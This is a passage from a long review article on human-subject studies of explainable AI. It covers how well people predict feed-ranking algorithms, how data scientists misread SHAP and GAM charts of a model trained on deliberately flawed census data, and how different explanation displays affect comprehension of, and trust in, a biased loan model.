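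The single criteria may still have an effect of their own. The estimate for alignment has a standard error of 0.257, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with alignment more than doubling the odds.

### Why a language model can be easier to predict than a comma count

A participant can predict which of two posts GPT-4o will rate as sounding more factual without following any of the model's many calculations, because she can judge how factual a post sounds in her own way. If one post reports a court ruling and another calls the judge a disgrace, she can tell that the first will get the higher rating.

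Counting commas takes almost no computation, and anyone who knows the comma rule can apply it, but the rule is hard to think of. A few participants guessed it, while most people reading political posts look for patterns in a post's politics or popularity.

In every condition, participants who understood the rule could usually apply it. Those whose description matched their algorithm completely got 97.5% of predictions right, and those with a strong match got 90%. The comma algorithm would probably be very easy to predict if people were told that posts with proportionally more commas rank higher, but the experiment did not test this.

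### Right predictions from wrong beliefs

Many participants predicted well without finding the rule. Of the roughly 250 people who studied an algorithm that met all three criteria, 125, or about half, gave a description that matched it strongly or completely. The paper reports 61%, which does not match its own counts. Those 125 people averaged at least 90% on their predictions, so the other half must have averaged around 75% for the whole group to reach 85%.

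They could do this because features of the posts were correlated. In the pairs for the likes algorithm, the post with more likes always had more replies, retweets and views as well. A participant who believed that retweets decided the order could score 100%, and would never learn from the practice feedback that she was wrong. Putting the less toxic post first gave the same answer as the writing-quality algorithm on 85% of pairs. Some correlations were accidental. For an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns, two people got nearly every answer right by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower.

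Overall, 8% of participants scored at least 80% while holding a belief that had little or nothing to do with their algorithm. Someone guessing on 30 pairs would score that high less than once in a thousand attempts.

Most mistaken beliefs worked less well, and participants whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought the algorithm used it. Popowski and colleagues attribute this to how readily engagement comes to mind. However, the instructions had mentioned engagement and posting time as possible factors, which may have encouraged the belief.

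More than 50 participants started with a simple idea and added to it when a practice question proved them wrong. Others listed factors such as views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't say how these combined. Almost any ranking is consistent with such a list, so feedback can rarely show that it's wrong. Michael's folk theory about the News Feed lasted for a similar reason.

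### Prediction as a measure of understanding

Researchers call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict what it will do with new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways to test this. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the model's output for that input, then predict its output for a changed version of the input. Popowski and colleagues used forward simulation without an explanation. A counterfactual question, such as whether a post would move down if it kept its likes but lost its retweets, could have exposed the mistaken belief about retweets.

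People can also predict well from an explanation without being able to state the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The class depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch with varying accuracy. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Only 12 of those 23 named the rule, while nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule but struggled to put it into words.

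Asking people whether they understand is even less reliable. Baer and colleagues found that the group with the least accurate heatmaps averaged 52.5% accuracy, close to guessing, yet 37% of the group agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

How well people predict an AI's answers may not show how well they make decisions with its help, either. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. It explained its answers with either pictures of similar meals or a list of ingredients. When 183 people had to predict the AI's answers, they got 64% right with both kinds of explanation. In a second experiment, other people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they gave the right answer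 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the ingredient lists.

Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants in these tests because they are cheaper. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations, so a good score does not necessarily mean that an explanation would help a person.

### Are the criteria necessary and sufficient?

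Popowski and colleagues relied on argument rather than measurement to decide which algorithms met which criteria. For example, they count achievement as an available concept because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing successes, but others might disagree. The lack of an independent measure also makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can say after people fail to predict an algorithm that its concept must have been unavailable. The team proposes measures for future work, such as asking people which rules a sample feed brings to mind.

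The evidence that the criteria are sufficient comes from five algorithms, all of which the team had used in an earlier study, where people predicted them better than the rest. Every algorithm new to the 2026 experiment failed at least one criterion, so the experiment tests more broadly whether the criteria are necessary than whether they are sufficient.

In the earlier study, people also predicted a ranking by likes divided by views well above chance, although the team had classed it as not compact. Many held beliefs that were unrelated to the actual rule but happened to give the right answers, and accuracy fell in a follow-up using posts without the correlations that had made those beliefs work. The team then dropped the algorithm, partly for this reason and partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case. The explanation is convincing, but features are correlated in real feeds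 too, so an algorithm that fails a criterion may still be predictable in practice if its rankings closely match those of a simple rule.

Some of the failures were built into the design. Popowski and colleagues made several algorithms unaligned by moving posts at random, which limits the score of even someone who has found the rule. They acknowledge that some of the algorithms that failed compactness were very odd. One ranked posts by writing quality or by the reverse, depending on whether a post had more than the median number of likes. People's failure to predict such a rule does not show how many factors an ordinary algorithm can combine and still be predictable.

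The participants' task was easier than predicting a feed in everyday use in some ways and harder in others. Political posts have a lot in common, which probably made differences in tone easier to spot than in a mixed feed. Real users also get no practice questions with answers, rarely see the posts at the bottom of the ranking, and have to cope with changes to the algorithm. But they have months to learn and can share what they notice with each other, while participants had only minutes.

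X's feed is personalised, but none of the 25 algorithms in the experiment was. PPC Land reports that X's ranking no longer relies on hand-engineered features. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that the January 2026 code is less revealing than earlier versions, because any preference for certain content is now inside a trained model. A user might still sum up such a feed as "it shows me what I like". That idea is available and compact, but the experiment cannot show how well it would predict the ranking.

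### What the criteria add to simplifying a model

Simplifying a model mainly makes it more compact. A GAM does this, but its curves don't help much if the inputs are meaningless to the reader. A feature attribution can make an algorithm more available by drawing attention to something people would overlook, such as commas. Better accuracy can improve alignment, but it sometimes requires a more complex model. If a larger language model's judgments about which posts were caring matched readers' judgments, the theory implies that people would find its ranking easier to predict, even though the model would use far more computation.

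A shorter explanation can also be harder to use. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments that timed people as they worked with sets of rules. Some versions named a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. People took longer with these versions, perhaps because they had to learn the new name. Accuracy changed little. The researchers had expected the names to save time because they can make the rules more succinct, as they explain in a later version of the work, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). These participants had the rules in front of them, so complexity mostly slowed them down. People studying a feed have to discover the rule first, and complexity can prevent them from doing so.

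A designer can also start from the user's own description of a feed and have a language model rank posts by it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they wanted, using posts from the social network Bluesky. People often fail to foresee choices that matter, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour. An AI interviewer asked some participants about such gaps. Of these participants, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one based on their original description. The study measured preference and did not test whether people can predict a feed better when they have described it themselves.

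Knowing what an algorithm usually does is enough for some purposes. Someone who browses for entertainment may need to know only that popular posts rise and offensive ones sink. Popowski and colleagues contrast this user with someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery, and who needs to know exactly which content the algorithm treats as inappropriate. Their experiment compared only posts from opposite ends of the ranking, so it did not test whether people can predict how the algorithm ranks borderline posts like these.

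## Data scientists reading charts of a model's behaviour

Unlike feed users, who see only an algorithm's output, data scientists have the model, its training data and free software that charts how much each input contributes. They are supposed to use these charts to catch faults before a model affects anyone. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Interpreting Interpretability*, giving data scientists a model trained on data that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

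### Six planted problems

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built six common problems into an exercise. The exercise used the Adult Income dataset, from the 1994 US census. Each row gives a person's age, education, occupation and other details, and whether the person earned more than $50,000. A model learned to predict the earnings column from the others.

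Missing values in a dataset are often replaced with the average. Kaur and colleagues imitated a case where this goes wrong by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, and leaving the low earners alone. Suppose that 1,200 people really are 38 and that 400 of them, a third, are high earners. If 1,000 high earners of other ages are also recorded as 38, high earners make up 1,400 of the 2,200 people in that group, or 64%. The model then learns that an age of exactly 38 is a strong sign of high income, and a chart of age's contribution to the prediction shows a spike there. Real incomes don't jump at a single age, so the spike should prompt a data scientist to check the data.

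Eleven people at a large technology company each worked in a notebook, a document that combines code with charts. Six used InterpretML, a package that fits a GAM and draws its curves, and five used the SHAP package. Both tools rank the inputs by overall importance, chart the effect of each input and break down single predictions. Participants also had a printed tutorial. Six of the ten questions they were asked concerned the planted problems. They got credit for noticing a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion, or asked for more tests.

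| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Data out of date | Participants had to say whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | They had to suggest improvements from explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Gaps filled with the average | 10% of high earners had an age of 38 | 4 |
| Same information twice | Education appeared both as a category and as a number | 3 |
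| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal staff appeared under three different names | 1 |

According to the paper, participants noticed 2.5 problems each on average, although its own counts give 2.6. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The average overstates how well participants did because it includes two easier problems. Asking whether a model from 1994 still works nearly reveals the answer, and people can tell that 20 cases are too few without reading a chart closely. The other four problems required participants to spot something odd in the charts or the data. The eleven participants did this 11 times out of a possible 44.

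### Misuse and disuse

Automation researchers call relying on a tool too much *misuse* and relying on it too little *disuse*. Most of the 11 participants misused the charts. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence, did not know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test to compare average ages, found that the result agreed with the chart, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test could not have exposed the fault because it used the same altered ages as the model.

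The tools' reputation also led some participants to trust them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values, but knew the package was popular and assumed it showed them for a reason.

Two participants instead questioned the tools. One complained that the GAM tool drew pictures without interpreting them. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and eventually doubted that the tool showed anything new. This participant also noticed that different charts used different scales. Many others overlooked this and misjudged how much each input had contributed. The same participant asked whether reading a force plot, which combines all the positive and negative contributions in one red and blue bar, required calipers. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares force plots with five other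 designs.

### Charts with the wrong names

To test these findings on more people, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned each person to GAM or SHAP charts, and to normal or manipulated versions. For the manipulated versions, they rearranged the input names on the charts of overall importance and of single predictions so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. The planted faults were present in all four groups, so even people with normal charts had good reason to question the model.

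| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Rearranged compared with normal charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Confidence in understanding them | Higher | No significant difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | No significant difference |
| Belief that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only with rearranged charts | Lower |
| Belief that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
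| Readiness to deploy the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Suspicions voiced | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Rearranging the names made people doubt the model, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But this doubt did not affect their decision. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness for deployment above neutral, 14.2% rated it neutral and 18.3% rated it below neutral. Few mentioned suspicion in their written answers.

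The accuracy questions asked people to read something off a chart, such as the third most important input. Someone can find the third-longest bar without knowing what its length means, and most participants did not know. Only 5.6% correctly described the score axis on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two chart types. About half did not understand it at all. Many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the actual incomes in the data.

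The two tools explained different models, which confounds the comparison. InterpretML displayed its own GAM, while SHAP explained a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees. The researchers would have preferred one model for both, but computing SHAP values for the GAM was not feasible. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904, but models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. The SHAP charts may have been harder to read because LightGBM's behaviour was more complicated, or because of how the package draws them. The result therefore favours the GAM tool as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the explanation method.

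### Stories that fit the chart

Many participants based their deployment rating on experience, noting for instance that the performance figures looked like those of models that had worked before. Others took the existence of charts as evidence that the model was sound, and made up a story to fit what they saw. One person who was shown rearranged SHAP charts wrote that it made "actual sense" that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and white race indicated a high income. Another explained a positive score for widowhood by saying that widowed people inherit assets.

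Readers can easily invent explanations for these charts because almost any personal detail has some plausible link to income. If they can explain the rearranged chart as easily as the correct one, a good explanation isn't evidence that the chart is right. The more sceptical participants looked for details that did not fit. One asked what was happening with the "37/38 year olds", and another refused to deploy a model without an overall test score or confidence interval.

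### The same fault without ready-made charts

Everyone in the 2020 study had an explanation tool, so it could not show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 119 practitioners to one of five setups. The income data again included the false ages of 38 and the repeated education column. Two groups had static GAM or SHAP charts, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google. A control group had the data, a model and a notebook, and had to produce any explanations itself.

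| Setup | People | Minutes on five questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

The scores with the tools are even worse than they look, because someone guessing would average 40%. Each question had five answers, and two counted as correct. Participants often chose a wrong answer that seemed obvious from the chart, rather than simply guessing.

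Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to *satisficing*, or accepting an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. They had expected interactive tools to make people think more carefully, but these tools took more effort than the static charts and did not improve accuracy. Participants also complained about the number of colours, words and controls.

The control group could also get some explanations. Its optional hints included code for ranking the inputs and a chart of a single prediction. Its members used about three of the five hints, compared with about one and a half in the static-chart groups, and they also wrote more code and read more documentation. The experiment therefore compares ready-made charts with explanations that people had to seek out. It also cannot separate the effect of the charts from that of the extra 15 minutes.

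Recruitment may explain some of the low scores. The team advertised on social media and messaging platforms and relied on people's own ratings of their experience. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) later recruited through Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on an AI knowledge test. Interviews showed that most of these people knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study, so Naqvi and colleagues started again. Random assignment still makes the five groups in the 2024 experiment comparable, but some participants may have been less skilled than they said.

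### Why people trust numbers they cannot read

Some participants in the 2020 study trusted SHAP values without understanding them. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) investigated whether training in AI protects people from this. They compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online workers who had no background in AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and level of education.

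Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The robots took identical actions and differed only in the text shown beside them. One gave reasons, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only stated its action, such as "I will stand still". The third showed five unlabelled numbers.

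Participants did not know that these numbers were Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. The robot takes the action with the highest value, so someone who knows this can see which action it will take, but not why training gave that action the highest value.

Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, on confidence in their ability, and on willingness to give them a second chance. Across all the rankings, the robot that gave reasons had 5.5 times the odds of a higher rank than the robot that stated its actions, which in turn had 2.66 times the odds of the robot with numbers. The AI students had 2.15 times the online workers' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher. The students found that robot harder to understand than the one that stated its actions, but more intelligent. The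 online workers preferred the robot that stated its actions to the one with numbers on every measure except intelligence, where they showed no significant preference among the three robots.

Both groups trusted the numbers too much, for different reasons. The students saw numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and expected to use them to find faults. One said that the numbers would be the most useful output for debugging "if I were to understand" them. A few worked out that the robot chose the highest number. Some online workers took their own confusion as evidence of the robot's ability. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". All three robots used the same algorithm, so none was more intelligent than the others.

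The study by Ehsan and colleagues doesn't show that sentences are a safer kind of explanation. The robot's reasons came from a separate language system, designed to produce what a person might have said while taking the same actions. The reasons were plausible but did not describe the calculation behind the choice. The robot also made jokes, which people enjoyed. The study measured impressions and did not test whether anyone could predict the robots' behaviour. The groups may also have differed in ways other than AI training, such as familiarity with technology.

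### What experience changes

In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less ready to deploy the model, but the relationships were weak. Experience correlated at −0.17 with believing that the explanations were reasonable and at −0.27 with believing that the model was reasonable. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs. The 2024 experiment also found no sign that experience with machine learning or explanation tools prevented satisficing.

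After changing how they recruited participants, Naqvi and colleagues observed 12 experts and 11 novices using SHAP on data about Titanic passengers. Novices answered 81% of ten questions correctly and experts 74%, but with groups this small, chance could easily produce this difference. Both groups were highly confident, at about 6 out of 7. "Expert" is also relative here, since all the participants were between 21 and 30.

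The two groups reached these similar scores in different ways. Novices studied the charts in detail, returned to them before answering and generally treated SHAP as the truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, when the opposite was true, and then found that a single prediction agreed with this mistaken reading. Experts began with a hypothesis about the data, skimmed the charts and often wrote their own code to check them. They wanted to know how SHAP calculated its values before relying on it.

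The experts' caution sometimes led to disuse. Several noticed outputs that looked biased by unusual cases, but blamed SHAP for problems that lay in the data or the model. Only two recognised that the charts had helped reveal these problems. Experts who dismiss a strange chart as the tool's fault may miss a problem in the data or the model, just as novices may when they accept the chart.

Novices also tend to like explanations more than experts do. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation module in DashAI, software for building models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts used SHAP, a ranking of the inputs, and charts of each input's effect. At least 80% completed each task, such as generating and analysing a chart. Novices were more satisfied with the explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts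 wanted more detail. The high completion rates show that people could operate the module, but they are little evidence of whether people would catch a bad model, because the tasks did not include a planted fault.

### Changes to the charts and the workflow

The best-supported change is to have people examine the data themselves before they see an explanation. In the example above, a count of people at each age would show almost twice as many 38-year-olds as there should be. One of Naqvi's experts said they would rather plot the ages than look at SHAP values. The 2024 experiment suggests that this kind of work helps, although it did not test whether people who explore the data first go on to use ready-made charts better. It would also take time, as the control group's 20 minutes show.

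Charts also need clear descriptions of what their scores mean. In the 2020 survey, the axis titles were just "Score" and "Shap value", and many people repeated the title when asked to explain the axis. The tutorials had contained the details, so adding more documentation is unlikely to be enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes printing instructions for interpreting each explanation beside it, along with information on how stable it is. In one example, a loan applicant learns that saving 100 Deutschmarks would reverse a refusal, but only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. The proposal is based on mathematical and legal analysis, and studies with users are needed to show whether people read the cards.

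Making the model itself readable has limited benefits. In a 2020 study, GAM users read their charts more accurately but were just as ready to deploy a faulty model. In a 2024 study, GAM users scored only slightly above guessing. Clear explanations may even make people overconfident. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people were more likely to misinterpret explanations of models that seemed easy to understand. Not everyone can switch to readable models, either. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners and found that only nine used such models exclusively, while the other 34 used post-hoc methods.

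More detailed charts have had mixed results. Some show how an input's effect changes with the values of other inputs, which a single curve hides. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested such charts on 25 people, from novices to experts, after giving them instructions. Participants answered more accurately and found the charts easier to use, but they also became more confident. *FINCH* (2025) tested people with long experience of machine learning on a different display of how inputs interact. All of them struggled with it, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

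Another option is to have readers state an interpretation and then test it. In *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025) built a tool in which readers write down what they think a SHAP chart shows. A language model turns the sentence into a precise claim, and the tool highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a more suitable one. For example, a reader might look at a scatter plot and write that blood pressure raises the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients. A second chart, which makes the number of patients easier to judge, shows that this is wrong. In a trial with 25 online participants, people who had missed an error in a statement spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the new charts. The trial had no control group, so some of them might have found the error just by looking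 again.

Naqvi and colleagues suggest that experts and novices on a team should record their interpretations separately before discussing them, so that novices don't drop something they noticed because an expert disagrees. The study observed people working alone, so the suggestion is untested. A team could try it by planting a fault like the false 38-year-olds in a copy of its own data and seeing who finds it.

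## One loan decision drawn in six different charts

The data scientists in the last section misread charts whose numbers were correct, perhaps partly because of how the software displayed the data. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed people the same loan decisions in six common displays. They measured how well people understood the model, whether they noticed its bias, and how much they trusted it.

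The model was trained on census data and favoured men. It used five inputs: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan. The model widened this gap, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw seven scenarios: three men, three women, and a man and a woman who were identical on every input except sex. The model approved one of this pair and refused the other.

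### What each display leaves to the reader

Suppose the model gives a woman an approval probability of 0.40. The average is 0.30, her education adds 0.20, her working hours add 0.05, and her sex takes away 0.15. The six displays would present her case like this:

| Display | What the reader sees | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked arrows, red for increases and blue for decreases, leading from 0.30 to 0.40 | Whether 0.40 means yes or no |
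| SHAP force | One bar, with red and blue sections that meet at 0.40 | The same, and the size of each contribution from the width of its section |
| LIME | Bars pointing in two directions, a separate chart of the chances of yes and no, and a table of her details | How the three parts fit together |
| ELI5 | A table of contributions, from deep green at the top to deep red at the bottom | How the total score relates to a probability |
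| Ceteris-paribus | One small chart per input, showing how the prediction would change if only that input changed | Which input matters most, and whether her current value helps or hurts |
| Anchors | A rule, such as "if she works 40 hours or less and is female, the answer is almost always no", with examples that fit and break it | How much each input contributes |

*Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things equal". LIME normally makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, while ELI5 traces contributions through a model's decision trees. But Kaufman and colleagues gave the displays the same contributions in the same order, using SHAP's order as the default. The study therefore compares ways of drawing the numbers, and a high score for LIME does not mean it calculates better explanations than SHAP.

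### Scores for comprehension, perceived bias and trust

The study included 818 people in eleven online surveys of about 75 people each. Six surveys, with 438 people, compared the displays, and the other five were for follow-up experiments. About three-quarters of the participants said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it.

After each scenario, participants answered comprehension questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which input had the most predictive power, and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. They rated five items on trust, including whether the model was accurate and whether they would trust it to decide on a loan for themselves or for others. They also answered four yes-or-no questions on perceived bias, such as whether the model was fair and whether it included potentially discriminating factors. The researchers added up each measure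 over all the scenarios. The three totals have different ranges, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

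Comprehension scores averaged 39.0 for the four charts that explicitly show the size and direction of each contribution, and 23.5 for the two that require readers to infer them. People's judgments of their own understanding correlated with their actual scores at only 0.33.

The two SHAP charts contain the same information, and participants had similar comprehension scores with both, but trust was 6.2 points lower with the force plot. The paper reports an overall test for trust across the six displays (*p* = 0.03), which does not establish that trust differed between these two.

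People who saw the ceteris-paribus display perceived the least bias, which is odd because that display shows most directly whether a man with the woman's record would get the loan. It includes a chart for sex with two bars, one for a man and one for a woman, with everything else held constant. In the example above, the bars might stand at 0.55 and 0.40. The chart for sex was one of several, and perhaps many readers did not realise what the comparison meant.

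The ceteris-paribus display scored low on comprehension partly because of the questions asked. Most of the points came from saying which way each input pushed the decision (27.8 of LIME's 41.2), and contribution charts show this in colour. Ceteris-paribus charts are meant to show what would happen if an input changed, which the study did not ask about. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that these charts were not designed to show importance, and their tutorial taught participants to estimate it from how much each curve varied.

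People also make such estimates without a tutorial. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit limit. All nine judged how much each input had influenced the current score from the shape or steepness of similar curves, which do not show this. With contribution charts, four people made the reverse mistake and assumed that an input with a negative score had to be increased to improve the result.

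### Why understanding went with lower trust

Among participants in the six surveys, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), but comprehension accounted for only about 8% of the variation in trust (0.28 squared).

Kaufman and colleagues then tested whether perceived bias could explain the link, using a *mediation analysis*. This splits the relationship between two measures into a part that runs through a third measure and a part that does not. It had three steps:

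1. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias.
2. Each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, among people with equal comprehension.
3. Multiplying the two gives the indirect path: 0.27 × −2.35 = −0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension.

The remaining direct effect of comprehension on trust was +0.05, which was not statistically significant. So among people who perceived the same amount of bias, those who understood the model better trusted it about as much as those who understood it less.

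These figures describe differences between people and are a poor guide to what happens when a designer replaces one display with another. LIME scored 18.2 points higher than Anchors on comprehension, so the analysis would predict about 10.6 points less trust, but the actual difference was 3.7 points. A careful or sceptical person might score well on the questions and also be slow to trust any lending model, which would produce a negative correlation even if understanding had no effect on trust.

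The measures of perceived bias and trust also overlap. Two of the perceived-bias items were about whether the model used all the inputs it should and no unnecessary ones. Someone who thought a lender should consider credit history would count as perceiving more bias, and would probably also doubt the model's accuracy, which was one of the trust items. Some of the −2.35 may therefore come from both measures picking up general disapproval of the model.

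Self-interest was much more strongly associated with trust than any display was. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they believed that it would give them a loan, or that it would be right to refuse them.

### Three experiments that changed one thing at a time

A correlation cannot show that the display caused the change in trust, so the team ran three experiments, each comparing two surveys. The results below are in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

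| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris-paribus charts gained explicit values | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model replaced the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| The display made the same bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, half of the participants could move the mouse over a ceteris-paribus chart to see the model's output and the size and direction of the input's effect. These participants understood more, perceived more bias and trusted the model less than the other half did.

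The second experiment used a new display that combined features associated with high comprehension, such as LIME's probability bar and table. One group saw the biased model, and the other saw a model trained to recommend loans at nearly equal rates to men and women, and to older and younger people. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (0.790 compared with 0.814), but people trusted it more.

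The third experiment compared two versions of the combined display for the same model. One had numbered axes and ceteris-paribus charts that appeared when the mouse moved over an input, and the other had neither. People who saw the version with more information perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although it discriminated just as much in both.

This is the most worrying of the three results, but also the least certain. With about 75 people in each survey, a difference of 0.20 would normally give a *p*-value of around 0.2, which is weak evidence. The paper reports a value below 0.001, which suggests the analysis treated each person's answers to the seven scenarios as if they came from different people. The effects of explicit values on comprehension and of the fairer model on trust are large enough to pass a stricter test, but the trust effects in the first and third experiments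 might not be.

### What happens when the model is fair

The "inverse relationship between comprehension and trust" in the paper's subtitle refers specifically to biased models. Participants who trusted this model less after understanding it were right to do so, because it refused nearly all women, and in one scenario sex alone decided the outcome.

The second experiment suggests the opposite for a fair model, since people who could read the display well trusted the fairer model more. But both groups saw the same display. To find out whether understanding raises or lowers trust in a fair model, researchers would also have to show that model in a hard-to-read display. Comparing all four combinations of model and display would also show which display best helps people tell the two models apart, which is more useful to measure than average trust.

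Some participants considered even the fair model discriminatory because sex and age appeared in the chart. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys judged the model they saw to be discriminatory, perhaps in part because the data had only two categories for sex. An input's name can raise suspicion even if the model hardly uses that input. Kaufman and colleagues note that many people already know about gender bias in AI. Participants might have missed a bias that gets less publicity.

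In earlier work, better understanding had no visible effect on trust. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 online workers to study an algorithm with no planted bias that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw its workings in a bar that added up the weighted inputs and marked the boundaries between the groups. Some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. Others had both features or neither, and a control group had only a list of the inputs.

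The test had twelve questions. Most people expect higher grades to help, so a correct answer about grades may show only common sense. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three inputs and asked what increasing them would do. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. People who could both see the model's workings and change an applicant's details got 2.9 more, those who could only change the details got 2.3 more, and those who could only see the workings got 1.3 more. Browsing a fixed set of applicants with the workings hidden added 0.6, which was not statistically significant, although the paper's text counts it as an improvement.

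People who could change the details took nearly five minutes longer on average. They seem to have had the display while they answered, so they may have found some answers by trying out changes rather than by learning how the algorithm works. The result still contrasts with the interactive tools that failed to help machine-learning practitioners in 2024. Cheng's display was much simpler than those tools, with one applicant, fifteen inputs and an answer that updated at each change.

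Trust differed between the five groups by at most 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but the uncertainty was about half a point either way, so modest effects remain possible. Participants' comments suggest why an explanation might not change their minds. Some objected to any machine making the final decision, and others wanted the chance to argue their case to a person. Explaining how the algorithm weighs test scores addresses neither concern. The hidden names also made some people suspicious, but all five groups saw them.

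Other research finds that explanations tend to raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, though a pooled average cannot show how much of the extra trust was deserved. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied a method that searches for good settings and found that trust rose whether the explanation used rules, a visual display or ordinary language. With rules, the average trust score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. These results are compatible with Kaufman and colleagues' findings if the explanations did not reveal a serious fault.

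### Accurate details that hide discrimination

The busier display in the third experiment still contained the evidence of bias. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested explanations that omitted that evidence but were otherwise accurate. The model in the study predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

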